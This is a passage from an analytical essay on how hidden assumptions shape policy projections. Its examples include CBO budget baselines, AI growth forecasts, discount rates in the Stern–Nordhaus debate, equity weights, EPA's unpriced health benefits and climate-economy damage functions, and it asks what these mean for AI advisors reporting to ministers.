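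The choice of baseline was material in the sense defined above. Senator Jeff Merkley had asked CBO whether the finance title would raise deficits by more than $1.5 trillion over the decade, and whether it would raise them after 2034. The answer to both questions was yes on the current-law baseline and no on the other. CBO named the baseline on each estimate, so its own readers could see which one it had used. But an AI advisor asked what the law does to the deficit can find two CBO estimates with opposite signs, and if its memo quotes one without the baseline, the minister learns very little from it.

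Both baselines have critics. Brady (2020), in *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, argued that current-policy figures would give cost estimates better context. Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* calls the treatment of expiring laws the most notable shortcoming of the official rules. The Washington Examiner describes the current-policy baseline as a novel accounting method that suggests making the 2017 tax cuts permanent costs nothing. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten of the law's own temporary provisions permanent would bring its cost to about $5 trillion, including interest.

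The two columns are useful for different questions. Someone who wants to know how much more the government will borrow because Congress acted needs the current-law figure. The current-policy figure is closer to what a household means by a tax change, since it starts from the taxes people already pay.

Both columns hold the size of the economy constant. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that a conventional estimate accounts for how people respond to a law, for example by claiming a benefit or planting a different crop, but not for any resulting change in the size of the economy. The $3.4 trillion also excludes interest on the extra debt (CBO, August 2025). The American Action Forum puts the total with interest at $4.1 trillion.

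CBO later included the economy's response to the law. In a working paper on its methods, CBO (2026) describes how lower taxes and higher spending raise demand, how the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, and how growing debt pushes rates up further in later years. In its central estimate, an extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over the first four quarters but only $0.50 over eight, because output later falls below where it would have been. The effect would be larger if interest rates were near zero, where CBO expects little reaction from the Federal Reserve. With interest and economic changes included, CBO (2026) put the law's effect at $4.7 trillion in its February outlook. Part of the increase comes from the period covered, 2026 to 2035, which leaves out 2025, when the law slightly reduced the deficit.

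### Growth from AI

Economists' projections of how much AI will add to growth differ far more than the two budget columns do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Daron Acemoglu, who projects a 0.71% rise in US productivity over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach GDP growth of 18% a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with one year's growth. Added to baseline growth of 2% a year, Acemoglu's figure would make the economy about 23% larger after a decade, while growth of 18% a year would make it more than five times as large.

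Acemoglu's projection differs from Korinek's mainly in that it holds constant the set of tasks AI can do. Acemoglu divides work into easy tasks, where success is simple to measure and the steps are clear, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. AI learns the easy tasks, and workers move to the hard ones, where AI contributes little. On this view, AI affects only about 5% of output. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuum and assumes that AI keeps learning harder tasks.

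A rough formula shows how much depends on this:

gain = s × c

In the formula, s is the share of output that AI affects and c is the average cost saving there. With s at 5%, a gain of 0.71% implies a saving of about 14%. If the share rose to 100% and the saving stayed the same, the gain would be 14% over ten years, which is less than one year of Korinek's fastest growth. So moving the boundary between easy and hard tasks cannot produce explosive growth unless the rest of the economy also changes. The formula does not account for what happens once machines can do nearly every task, when the number of workers no longer limits output and firms can use machines to build more machines.

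Other forecasters in the dispute disagree about other quantities that a projection may hold constant. OECD economists, who project barely 0.5% of extra growth a year, expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption. Goldman Sachs projects 1.5% and expects investors to overcome these obstacles. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the research group Epoch AI, ask what happens if AI also produces ideas. In most growth theory, the supply of human researchers limits discovery, so a new technology raises the level of output once and growth then returns to its old rate. If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers depends on computing power, and growth itself can speed up.

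Early data cannot settle much of this. AI Frontiers noted in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI and that wage gaps between occupations had not narrowed. We would expect this if Acemoglu is right, but also if the boundary has only begun to move. A finance ministry that receives one of the growth figures needs to know whether the projection behind it holds the boundary constant.

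### An adversary who responds

An adversary has every reason to respond to a policy in whatever way defeats it, so security projections are particularly sensitive to frozen behaviour. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of combat during the First World War:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers of units on the two sides. Each B unit destroys A units at the rate b, and each A unit destroys B units at the rate a, so dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. If the two sides have equally good weapons, the larger one wins, and the number of its surviving units is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two starting numbers.

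Suppose a defence ministry has 80 units and its adversary has 100. In a fight to the end, the adversary would win with 60 left. The ministry asks an AI advisor whether buying 40 more units would change this. It would if the adversary stayed at 100, because the ministry would then win with 66 of its 120 units left. The table shows what happens if the adversary responds.

| Adversary's response | Units on each side | Result |
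|---|---|---|
| None | 120 against 100 | Ministry wins with 66 left |
| Buys 20 units | 120 against 120 | Both sides destroyed |
| Buys 30 units | 120 against 130 | Adversary wins with 50 left |
| Buys nothing, but hides its units | 120 against 100 | Adversary wins with 28 left |

If the adversary buys r units for each one the ministry buys, the ministry needs more than 20/(1 − r) new units to win. This threshold is 20 if r is zero and 40 if r is one half. If r is 1 or more, no purchase is large enough.

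In the last row, the adversary changes the structure of the equations. When its units hide, the ministry has to fire into an area without seeing its targets, and hits become rarer as fewer targets remain. The second equation becomes dB/dt = −cAB. With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0.01, the ministry's fire is as effective at the start as before, but the adversary wins with a final strength of 100 − 0.005 × 120², or 28. Losses in the first few minutes would match the original equations, so an analyst who relied on them would wrongly predict that the ministry wins.

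Lanchester's equations also hold many things constant. They leave out retreat, surrender and reinforcements, so the 66 survivors are not a forecast. The example shows only that the advice to buy depends on the adversary doing nothing.

### Why hold anything constant?

Holding other factors constant helps isolate the effect of one cause. CBO's February 2026 outlook raised projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion compared with a year earlier. The budget law added $4.7 trillion and immigration measures $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion and other changes made up the rest. Because the $1.4 trillion combines all these changes, a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell how much the law added and might think it added little. CBO estimated the $4.7 trillion by comparing budgets with and without the law, assuming tariff and immigration policy as of April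 2025. It warns that actual outcomes will differ because later changes interact with the law.

CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes baseline projections as a benchmark for measuring legislation, not as predictions. CBO also does not guess how Congress will amend a law. If it did, its estimate of a bill would mix the bill's effects with guesses about future votes, and estimates for two bills would no longer be comparable.

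Letting a quantity vary also means replacing a fixed value with an assumption about how it changes, and people can disagree about that assumption more than about the original value. CBO found that the budget law would widen deficits even with economic effects included, but the White House Council of Economic Advisers projected that growth from the Senate version would cut them by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion. A projection in which everything responds to everything else can produce almost any result, and readers may be unable to tell which assumption produced it.

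This defence works for things that would happen regardless of the policy, but it is much weaker for the policy's own consequences. Holding immigration policy fixed helps isolate a tax law's effect, but an analyst who holds Indonesia's purchases fixed while projecting the effect of a tariff on Indonesia has left out part of that effect. The same objection applies to climate models that keep economic growth on a fixed path however much the climate warms.

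Often nobody can estimate a reaction well enough to include it. An advisor can then report both versions, as CBO did with its baselines, or report how strong the reaction must be to change the decision. The purchase of 40 units, for example, stops being enough once the adversary buys one unit for every two the ministry buys. A minister can ask people who know the adversary whether it is likely to buy that many, but could hardly do so if the advisor had only recommended buying.

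## What a projection counts, and how much each thing weighs

After deciding what may change, an analyst still has to add up the results. A single figure for "the benefit" combines different kinds of outcome, such as lost houses and lost lives, that happen to different people in different years. As a formula:

V = Σ d(t) × w(i) × p(k) × x(i, k, t)

Here x is the amount of outcome k that happens to person i in year t, and p is the value of one unit of that outcome, usually in dollars. The weight w applies to the person, the weight d applies to the year, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes, people and years. The analyst has to choose which outcomes to include, whose outcomes to include, what unit to value them in, and how much weight to give each year, and anything left out effectively gets a weight of zero.

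### Where a discount rate comes from

The sea wall calculation took its discount rate as given. Economists who want to justify a rate often start from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is r, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down people's wellbeing only because it comes later. η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A 1% rise in someone's consumption makes one more dollar worth about 1% less to that person if η is 1, and about 2% less if η is 2.

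The rule follows from asking what an extra dollar in t years is worth compared with a dollar now. To someone who consumes c, an extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−η). By year t, growth has multiplied consumption by e^(gt), so the dollar then adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing as it would today. The analyst marks this down again, by e^(−δt), because it comes later:

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

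The result is ordinary discounting at the rate δ + ηg. The rule discounts a future dollar by δ because later wellbeing counts for less, and by ηg because later people will be richer and need the dollar less. If people get poorer instead, ηg is negative. With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate is −0.9%, and a future dollar is worth more than a dollar today.

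### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over the values of these symbols followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first climate-economy models, was using a δ of about 1.5%, an η of about 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years has a present value of $249 billion at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep emission cuts, while Nordhaus favoured starting slowly and tightening later.

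The table starts from Stern's values and puts in Nordhaus's.

| Change to Stern's values | Discount rate | Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Growth of 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| η of 2 | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| δ of 1.5% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| All three | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Growth is the only one of the three inputs that can be checked against later data, and changing it alone halves the figure. Most of the 53-fold gap comes from δ and η.

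Stern argued for a low δ on ethical grounds. A person's date of birth seems no better a reason to discount their wellbeing than their place of birth, and Ramsey had called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible". Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, rather than zero, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, which at that rate is almost 10% over a century.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the return people actually get on investments. At 5.5%, $4.7 billion grows to $1 trillion in a century. A government that spends $249 billion to prevent the $1 trillion loss gives up an investment that would have grown to about $53 trillion, so on this view a low discount rate makes future people poorer. The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted a low δ but objected to Stern's η. In a simple economy where capital earns 4%, the best share of output to save is (4 − δ)/(4η),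 which is 97.5% on Stern's values, far more than any society saves.

Nordhaus also imagined a fault in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, for ever. On Stern's values, people today should give up 56% of a year's world consumption to prevent it. Most of that absurd-sounding figure comes from assuming that the losses never end. If they lasted only a century, the same values would justify giving up about 7.5% of a year's consumption to prevent losses that add up to 10% of a year's consumption.

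The investment argument is also incomplete, because future people would be better off only if someone invests the money for a hundred years and gives the proceeds to those who suffer the loss. Market returns also reflect what living people want for their own savings, and people born in 2100 have no part in that market. Still, Nordhaus's argument is a good reason to compare a climate policy with other ways of helping the same people, whichever δ one prefers.

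*Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling* (Bistline, Budolfson and Francis, 2020) calls the discounting debate a success story. Economists and philosophers never agreed on a rate, but over decades of argument, modellers learned to state the rate they use and to test others. The paper also points out that the modelling behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming did not include tests of other discounting assumptions.

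### The rates in US federal guidance

An AI advisor might avoid the dispute by using an official rate, but the official US rate has changed twice since 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for analysing regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. According to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, the 2023 revision dropped the 7% and set a default of 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling in steps to 1.1% for effects from 2164 to 2172. OMB rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks US environmental data, argues that experts widely support 2% and reports a legal objection to how the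 administration withdrew it.

The usual reason for using a discount rate that falls over time is uncertainty about the right rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or less than one cent today. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the corresponding rate falls closer to 1%.

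Under the reinstated pair of discount rates, the ministry's sea wall is worth building at 3%, where the benefit is $1.14 billion, but clearly not at 7%, where the benefit is $0.17 billion. US federal agencies report results at both rates, as the Environmental Protection Agency does in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). An advisor that reported only one result would be deciding for the ministry whether to build the wall.

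An advisor could also pick the wrong official rate. Each year OMB publishes another set of discount rates under Circular A-94. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (OMB, 2026) gives the 2026 rates, which are market interest rates that include inflation and range from 3.4% for three years to 4.1% for thirty. It also states that the yearly rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. A sea wall is a public investment, so an advisor who searched for the current federal discount rate, found 4.1% and applied it would be using a rate that OMB excludes for this purpose. The benefit would come out at $0.67 billion, and the memo could still truthfully cite a government source for the rate.

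### Whose gains and losses

The symbol η also applies to people alive at the same time. If a dollar is worth less to a rich person in 2100 than to a poorer person now, then it should also be worth less to a rich person now than to a poor one. Equity weights put this into the sum. Each person's dollars get the weight

w(i) = (c_ref/c_i)^η

where c_i is the person's consumption and c_ref is that of a reference person.

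Suppose one person consumes $50,000 a year and another $5,000. A policy costs the richer person $100 and saves the poorer one $40. Without weights, the policy has a net loss of $60. With η at 1 and the richer person as the reference, each of the poorer person's dollars counts as ten, so the $40 saving counts as $400 and the policy has a net gain of $300. Any η above about 0.4 makes the policy a net gain. With Nordhaus's η of 2, each of the poorer person's dollars counts as a hundred. An analyst who uses an η of 2 to discount the future because its people will be richer, but counts all present dollars equally, should explain why.

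The choice of reference person changes the size of the answer but not its sign. With the poorer person as the reference, the same policy at an η of 1 is worth $30 instead of $300. An advisor that compared the $300 with the unweighted cost of another project would be mixing units.

Critics of equity weights say that a government that wants to help the poorer person should transfer money instead. A transfer of $40 costs the richer person $40 plus administrative costs, rather than $100. As with Nordhaus's investment, this works if the transfer happens. It often can between citizens of one country, but it is much less likely between countries, where the unweighted sum then counts a loss to the poor as a small number.

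Some models use weights that have the opposite effect. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate to compare climate policies, often include Negishi weights. These multiply each region's wellbeing by a factor that is larger for richer regions and exactly cancels the extra value of a dollar to the poor. In the example, with η at 1, the poorer person's wellbeing would count one tenth as much, and the policy would again lose $60. Bistline and colleagues note that model documentation, if it mentions these weights at all, often describes them as equalising the shadow price of capital. Even a reader with the full source code could miss what the weights do. Bistline and colleagues would prefer the documentation to explain in plain English that the weights value lives lost in poorer nations less than lives lost in richer ones.

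Analysts can also give some people no weight. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, a Washington institute for environmental economics, recalls that EPA's main estimates for a power plant rule under the first Trump administration left out the global benefits of lower greenhouse gas emissions. Some would defend this because a government answers to its own citizens, but a reader who doesn't know about the omission will assume the figure covers everyone.

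### Cleaner air without a price

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). It announced this in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, which power stations and pipelines use. The rule tightens limits on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens them for large, efficient ones that run less than half the time.

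At a 3% discount rate, EPA estimates that the tighter limits cost $19.4 million and that the looser ones save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, because efficient turbines burn less fuel. The net saving is $33.8 million to $87.0 million. At a 7% rate, it is about $6 million to $27.5 million. EPA describes the health effects of the pollutants in words and gives the change in emissions in tons, but includes neither in the total.

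The omission could make this rule look either better or worse than it is. EPA's yearly figures to 2032 add up to a 765-ton fall in nitrogen oxide emissions if operators build two of the efficient turbines every five years, but a 220-ton rise if they build four. Emissions of ammonia, which also helps form fine particles, rise in both cases.

EPA also counts savings and costs over different time spans. It counts fuel savings over each efficient turbine's 30-year life, but the cost of the tighter limits only up to 2032. EPA discloses both choices, in separate parts of the analysis. If operating costs continued at their 2032 level for the rest of a 30-year life, they would add roughly $45 million at a 3% discount rate, enough to turn the low end of the saving into a small net cost. EPA believes its cost estimates for the smaller turbines are too high, so the true addition may be smaller.

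For larger rules, health benefits can far outweigh every other item in the analysis. When EPA tightened its national fine-particle standard in 2024, it projected up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 in benefits for each dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion. If health had no money value, an analysis of the same standard would show that cost and no dollar benefits.

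The usual way to price a lower risk of death is the value of a statistical life. In an example from Resources for the Future, people pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people do this, they pay $1 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. The figure measures what people pay for small reductions in risk, not the value of any particular person's life.

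EPA objects that past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". They often relied on one average benefit per ton of pollution for the whole country, although a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. EPA also considers the effects more uncertain where the air already meets the national standards. It says it will resume putting a dollar value on them once it is confident enough in the models. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who insisted that not monetising a health effect does not mean ignoring it or failing to value it.

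Resources for the Future replies that EPA's software has long produced a probability distribution as well as a single estimate, that panels of outside scientists repeatedly endorsed the methods, and that most experts see no safe threshold for fine particles. A national standard is a policy decision and doesn't mark the point where harm stops. The institute also notes that EPA treats costs differently, reporting them in dollars even though they are uncertain too.

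That last point is the most damaging. Uncertainty is a good reason to report a range, which EPA could have done. An average benefit per ton may well be wrong by a large factor for a single turbine, but zero is also an estimate, and an unlikely one for a pollutant that EPA itself links to premature death. National Law Review suggests that a court might ask why an agency counted cost savings in full but gave little or no weight to health.

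EPA stated its choice openly, so by the definition used here it was not a hidden assumption for anyone who read the analysis. It becomes one when an AI advisor tells a minister only that the turbine rule "saves up to $87 million". Such a summary will also go out of date, because EPA's head told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was developing a more precise way to price health benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Researchers outside government still put a price on health benefits. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that extra air pollution adds about $780 billion to the benefits lost through the repeal of US vehicle and power plant standards.

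### Chinese military spending in dollars

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the choice of unit can double a figure. China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025. At a market exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is $247 billion. But pay is lower and many goods are cheaper in China, and across the whole economy about 3.5 yuan buy what a dollar buys in the United States. At this rate, called purchasing power parity, the same budget is $509 billion. US spending is roughly $900 billion, so China's budget is 27% of that at the market rate and 57% at purchasing power parity.

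The market rate is right for what China buys abroad, such as imported aircraft engines. The purchasing-power rate is better for soldiers' pay, food and barracks, though it covers the whole economy, including haircuts and rents, which armies seldom buy. An analyst could combine the two rates. With a hypothetical split of 60% of the budget spent at Chinese prices and 40% at world prices, the total would be about $404 billion. Estimating the real split would require data on military prices that are hard to get.

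The market rate also misleads about trends. If the dollar rose to 7.92 yuan, China's budget would drop to $225 billion even if its forces did not shrink. Two advisors who agree on an adversary's spending in yuan could therefore give a defence ministry very different estimates of how fast that adversary is arming. Neither rate helps with items that the official budget leaves out, which is again a question of inclusion.

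### Is choosing a weight a value judgement?

The exchange rate differs from the other choices in this section. Once the ministry has said what it wants to know, one rate answers the question better, and someone who picks the other has made a mistake. Nobody can show in the same way that a δ of 0.1% is a mistake. Bistline and colleagues call an assumption value-laden if it takes a particular answer to a contentious ethical question for granted. The case for disclosing such assumptions runs like this:

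1. A projection meant for a decision has to weigh outcomes against each other.
2. Facts alone do not fix the weights.
3. So whoever sets the weights makes a value judgement.
4. People who are accountable for a decision should be able to see the value judgements in it.
5. So an advisor should show them the weights.

An advisor can report deaths, dollars and dates in separate columns and let the minister weigh them, which is often a good idea. But somebody still chose the columns, and a column headed "deaths" treats the death of a child and that of a 90-year-old as equal.

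Facts constrain the weights, as the savings argument against an η of 1 shows, but they leave a wide range. Nordhaus's method is the natural challenge to the claim about facts, since market returns are facts, as are the sums people pay for safer cars. But the step from "people discount their own future at this rate" to "the government should discount other people's future at this rate" is a moral one. It may be reasonable, but it needs a justification beyond the interest rate itself.

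The third step is awkward for AI advisors, because if a language model wrote 4% because the phrase was common in its training text, perhaps nobody judged anything. The weight still affects the decision, and the ministry has nobody to ask for the reasons, so the case for showing the weight seems stronger here than for a human economist. The fourth premise is itself a value judgement about government, and people who would rather leave such matters to experts may reject it.

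So far the argument concerns only weights. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that values enter the factual part of science too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Suppose p is the probability that a drug is safe, A the harm from accepting it if it isn't, and B the harm from rejecting it if it is. Accepting has the lower expected harm if

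p > A/(A + B)

If wrongly accepting the drug is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist needs a probability above 50% to accept it, but if wrongly accepting it is 99 times worse, the scientist needs more than 99%. Rudner contrasted a toxic drug with a batch of faulty belt buckles, where a mistake is less serious.

EPA gives the same kind of reason for not pricing health benefits. It says that because regulations have large effects on the economy, it must be confident in the benefits before using them. That bases the standard of evidence on the harm from one kind of mistake, regulating too much. An agency more worried about premature deaths would set a different standard.

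Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and let others apply their own values. Jeffrey pointed out that the same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and that no single verdict of "safe" could suit both uses. This is good advice for an AI advisor, which can report the chance of a flood and the break-even discount rate of 3.27% in the sea wall memo and let the ministry choose δ and η. Similarly, Resources for the Future wants EPA to report a distribution of benefits rather than say nothing about them.

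Rudner had anticipated the reply, and objected that saying "the probability is 60%" means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. This is less convincing than it looks, because one can be 60% confident of something without first accepting a theory about one's own confidence. Heather Douglas made a better objection in 2000, arguing that the risk of error arises long before anyone states a probability. In studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting a borderline case as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving it out would. Any probability a scientist later reports depends on those decisions.

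Douglas concluded that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not replace it. A pathologist may lean towards caution on a borderline slide, but must not report a tumour on a clear one because they think the chemical ought to be banned.

An AI agent that evaluates a sea wall makes many decisions of this kind. For example, it may discard a tide reading that looks like an instrument fault, which makes floods look rarer if the reading was real. The agent cannot follow Jeffrey's advice for every such decision, because it would never finish if it tried to pass them all to the ministry. The advice works for the few large weights that a minister can understand and change. For the rest, an advisor can at best state which way it leaned when in doubt.

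Showing the weights also leaves open who should set them. A common proposal in health economics is to involve the people a model affects, but Harvard and Winsberg (2024) find that philosophers have conflicting ideas of what involvement means. For the sea wall, it could mean letting the fishing families decide how to value their harbour, or only telling them how the ministry valued it.

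## What critics found in climate-economy models

In more than thirty years of debate, economists have learned a lot about how the assumptions in climate-economy models affect the results. The best-known model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus developed in 1992 and has revised many times. Economists use it to compare climate policies and to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage caused by emitting one more tonne.

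### The DICE loop

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the equations of the 2016 version, which moves forward in five-year steps. Each step starts with output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is world output before climate damage, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is population and A is productivity. The exponent α sets how much capital contributes relative to labour. Producing this output causes emissions:

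E = σ × (1 − μ) × Y + E_land

Here σ is emissions per dollar of output, μ is the share of those emissions that policy prevents, and E_land is emissions from land use. The ocean absorbs part of the carbon, and the rest stays in the air and warms the surface. A damage function, D(T), gives the share of output lost at T degrees of warming. People consume some of the output that remains after damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and invest the rest. The investment adds to K in the next step.

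Suppose output is $200 trillion a year, each dollar of output emits 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and policy prevents a quarter of emissions. The world then emits 30 billion tonnes a year. If warming has reached 3°C and the damage function gives a loss of 2.1% of output, the world loses $4.2 trillion that year. If people save a quarter of their income, about $1 trillion of that loss comes out of investment and the rest out of consumption.

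To find the best policy, a computer searches for the path of consumption and emission cuts that gives the highest total wellbeing after discounting. Stern and Nordhaus showed that the answer depends heavily on the discount rate, but critics have found several other assumptions that matter about as much.

### A damage curve beyond the data

In DICE, damage grows roughly with the square of warming. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought this gave implausibly small losses at high temperatures. In a paper circulated in 2010 and published in 2012, Weitzman proposed a function with an extra term:

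D(T) = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Without the last term, the curve is close to the one in DICE. It then takes 20.46°C of warming to halve world output, because the squared term equals 1 at that temperature. Weitzman chose the last term so that output halves at about 6°C.

| Warming | Loss without the last term | Loss in Weitzman's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
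| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

Global warming reached about 1.5°C in 2023. At that level the two curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in any economic record. There are no data for 6°C, so Weitzman's 50% is as much a judgement as the 8% it replaces.

The two curves also differ more at 3°C than the table suggests. The social cost of carbon depends on the slope of the curve, which is the damage from a little extra warming. At 3°C, another tenth of a degree costs about 0.14% of output without the last term and 0.31% with it. Two economists who nearly agree on the total damage at 3°C could therefore disagree by a factor of more than two about the harm from one more tonne. Cai reports that Weitzman's change significantly raises the social cost of carbon.

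Damage may also not rise smoothly with temperature. Cai and co-authors built a version of DICE in which warming raises the probability of passing a tipping point, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Including five tipping points that influence one another makes the initial social cost of carbon nearly eight times as high as it is without them.

Projected damage also depends on which temperature goes into the damage function. DICE uses the global yearly average, which hides heatwaves. Fillon (2025) finds that replacing it with daily temperatures in each region raises projected damage in 2050 by 25%. Neal (2025) adds weather in the rest of the world to models that had included only each country's own weather. Under a high-emissions scenario, this raises projected damage in 2100 from about 11% of world output to about 40%. With a damage function estimated this way, the best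 amount of warming in a recent climate-economy model falls from 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

### Damage to output or to growth

Modellers also have to decide how long damage lasts. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and the climate warms once, then stays hotter. If heat reduces the level of output by 1%, the economy runs 1% below its old path from then on. If heat takes one percentage point off growth every year, the economy is 39% below its old path after 50 years. If growth returns to 2% after ten years, the loss is 9%. These three cases look the same in the first year, since growth falls from about 2% to about 1% in each. Researchers need data from later years to distinguish them, and by then many other things have affected growth.

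This choice had a large effect on figures that central banks use. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their exposure. In November 2024, it adopted a new damage function, and its projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15% (NGFS, 2024). The new function covered rainfall and temperature swings as well as average temperature, but most of the increase came from letting the effects of a climate shock persist for up to ten years.

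The NGFS also switched from pessimistic to median settings when it adopted the new function. It had used pessimistic settings with the old function to correct for estimates it thought were probably too low. The correction was reasonable, but a bank that compared the two sets of results without reading the notes would have missed it.

In DICE, most growth comes from productivity and population, which follow paths that the modeller sets in advance. Climate damage can therefore slow growth only by reducing investment, as with the $1 trillion in the example above. At 2% a year, output grows more than sevenfold in a century. Even if 6°C of warming then caused Weitzman's 50% loss, output would still be about 3.6 times today's level.

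*Recalibrating Climate Risk* (Abrams, Hu and Dickenson Bampton, 2026) disputes this assumption. The report, which the University of Exeter produced with the think tank Carbon Tracker, draws on the judgement of 68 climate scientists in 12 countries. It concludes that at higher levels of warming, damage is likely to spread from one sector to another and undermine the conditions for growth. It also objects to measuring damage by GDP, which leaves out deaths and can rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output.

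The scientists' judgement is good evidence that the physical changes will be more disruptive than a smooth curve implies, but weaker evidence about economic growth, which is not their field. However, economists who assume steady growth at 4°C of warming are also extrapolating, because nobody has observed an economy under those conditions.

Fixed growth paths also make results easy to misread. The NGFS measures losses against a hypothetical world without climate change, and all its scenarios still show growth from today's level. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 26 years and then loses 15% is about 42% larger than at the start. A minister who hears "a 15% loss" may well think the country will be poorer than it is now.

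### Carbon removal later in the century

Most of the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses come from models that don't use the damage function. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* explains that these models take a temperature target as given and calculate the cheapest way to meet it. They describe energy and land use in much more detail than DICE does. But the cheapest route depends on which technologies the modeller makes available, particularly carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon.

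Discounting makes carbon dioxide removal in the distant future look cheap. Suppose removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, that cost is worth $17 today, so a model that minimises cost will select removal over an emission cut that costs $50 now. At 2%, it is worth $74, and the model will select the cut. If removal then turns out to be impossible on the scale assumed, the tonne will already be in the atmosphere and it will be too late to make the $50 cut.

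Nappo notes that recent analyses disagree about how far and how fast carbon removal could expand. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 debate in which Gaurav Gharde of the University of Manchester argued that removal serves in the models as a way to defer action, and that the land it needs creates conflicts in poorer countries.

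*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Ziehn, 2026) describes scenarios for the next generation of climate models, including some in which greenhouse gas concentrations will probably peak and then fall this century. Exploring such futures is reasonable. The problem arises when an official learns that a target is within reach but not how many tonnes of greenhouse gas somebody will have to remove later.

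Technology assumptions can also be too pessimistic. Bistline and colleagues point out that the price of solar power fell faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted, and that the scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment did not cover what happened.

### One country's data

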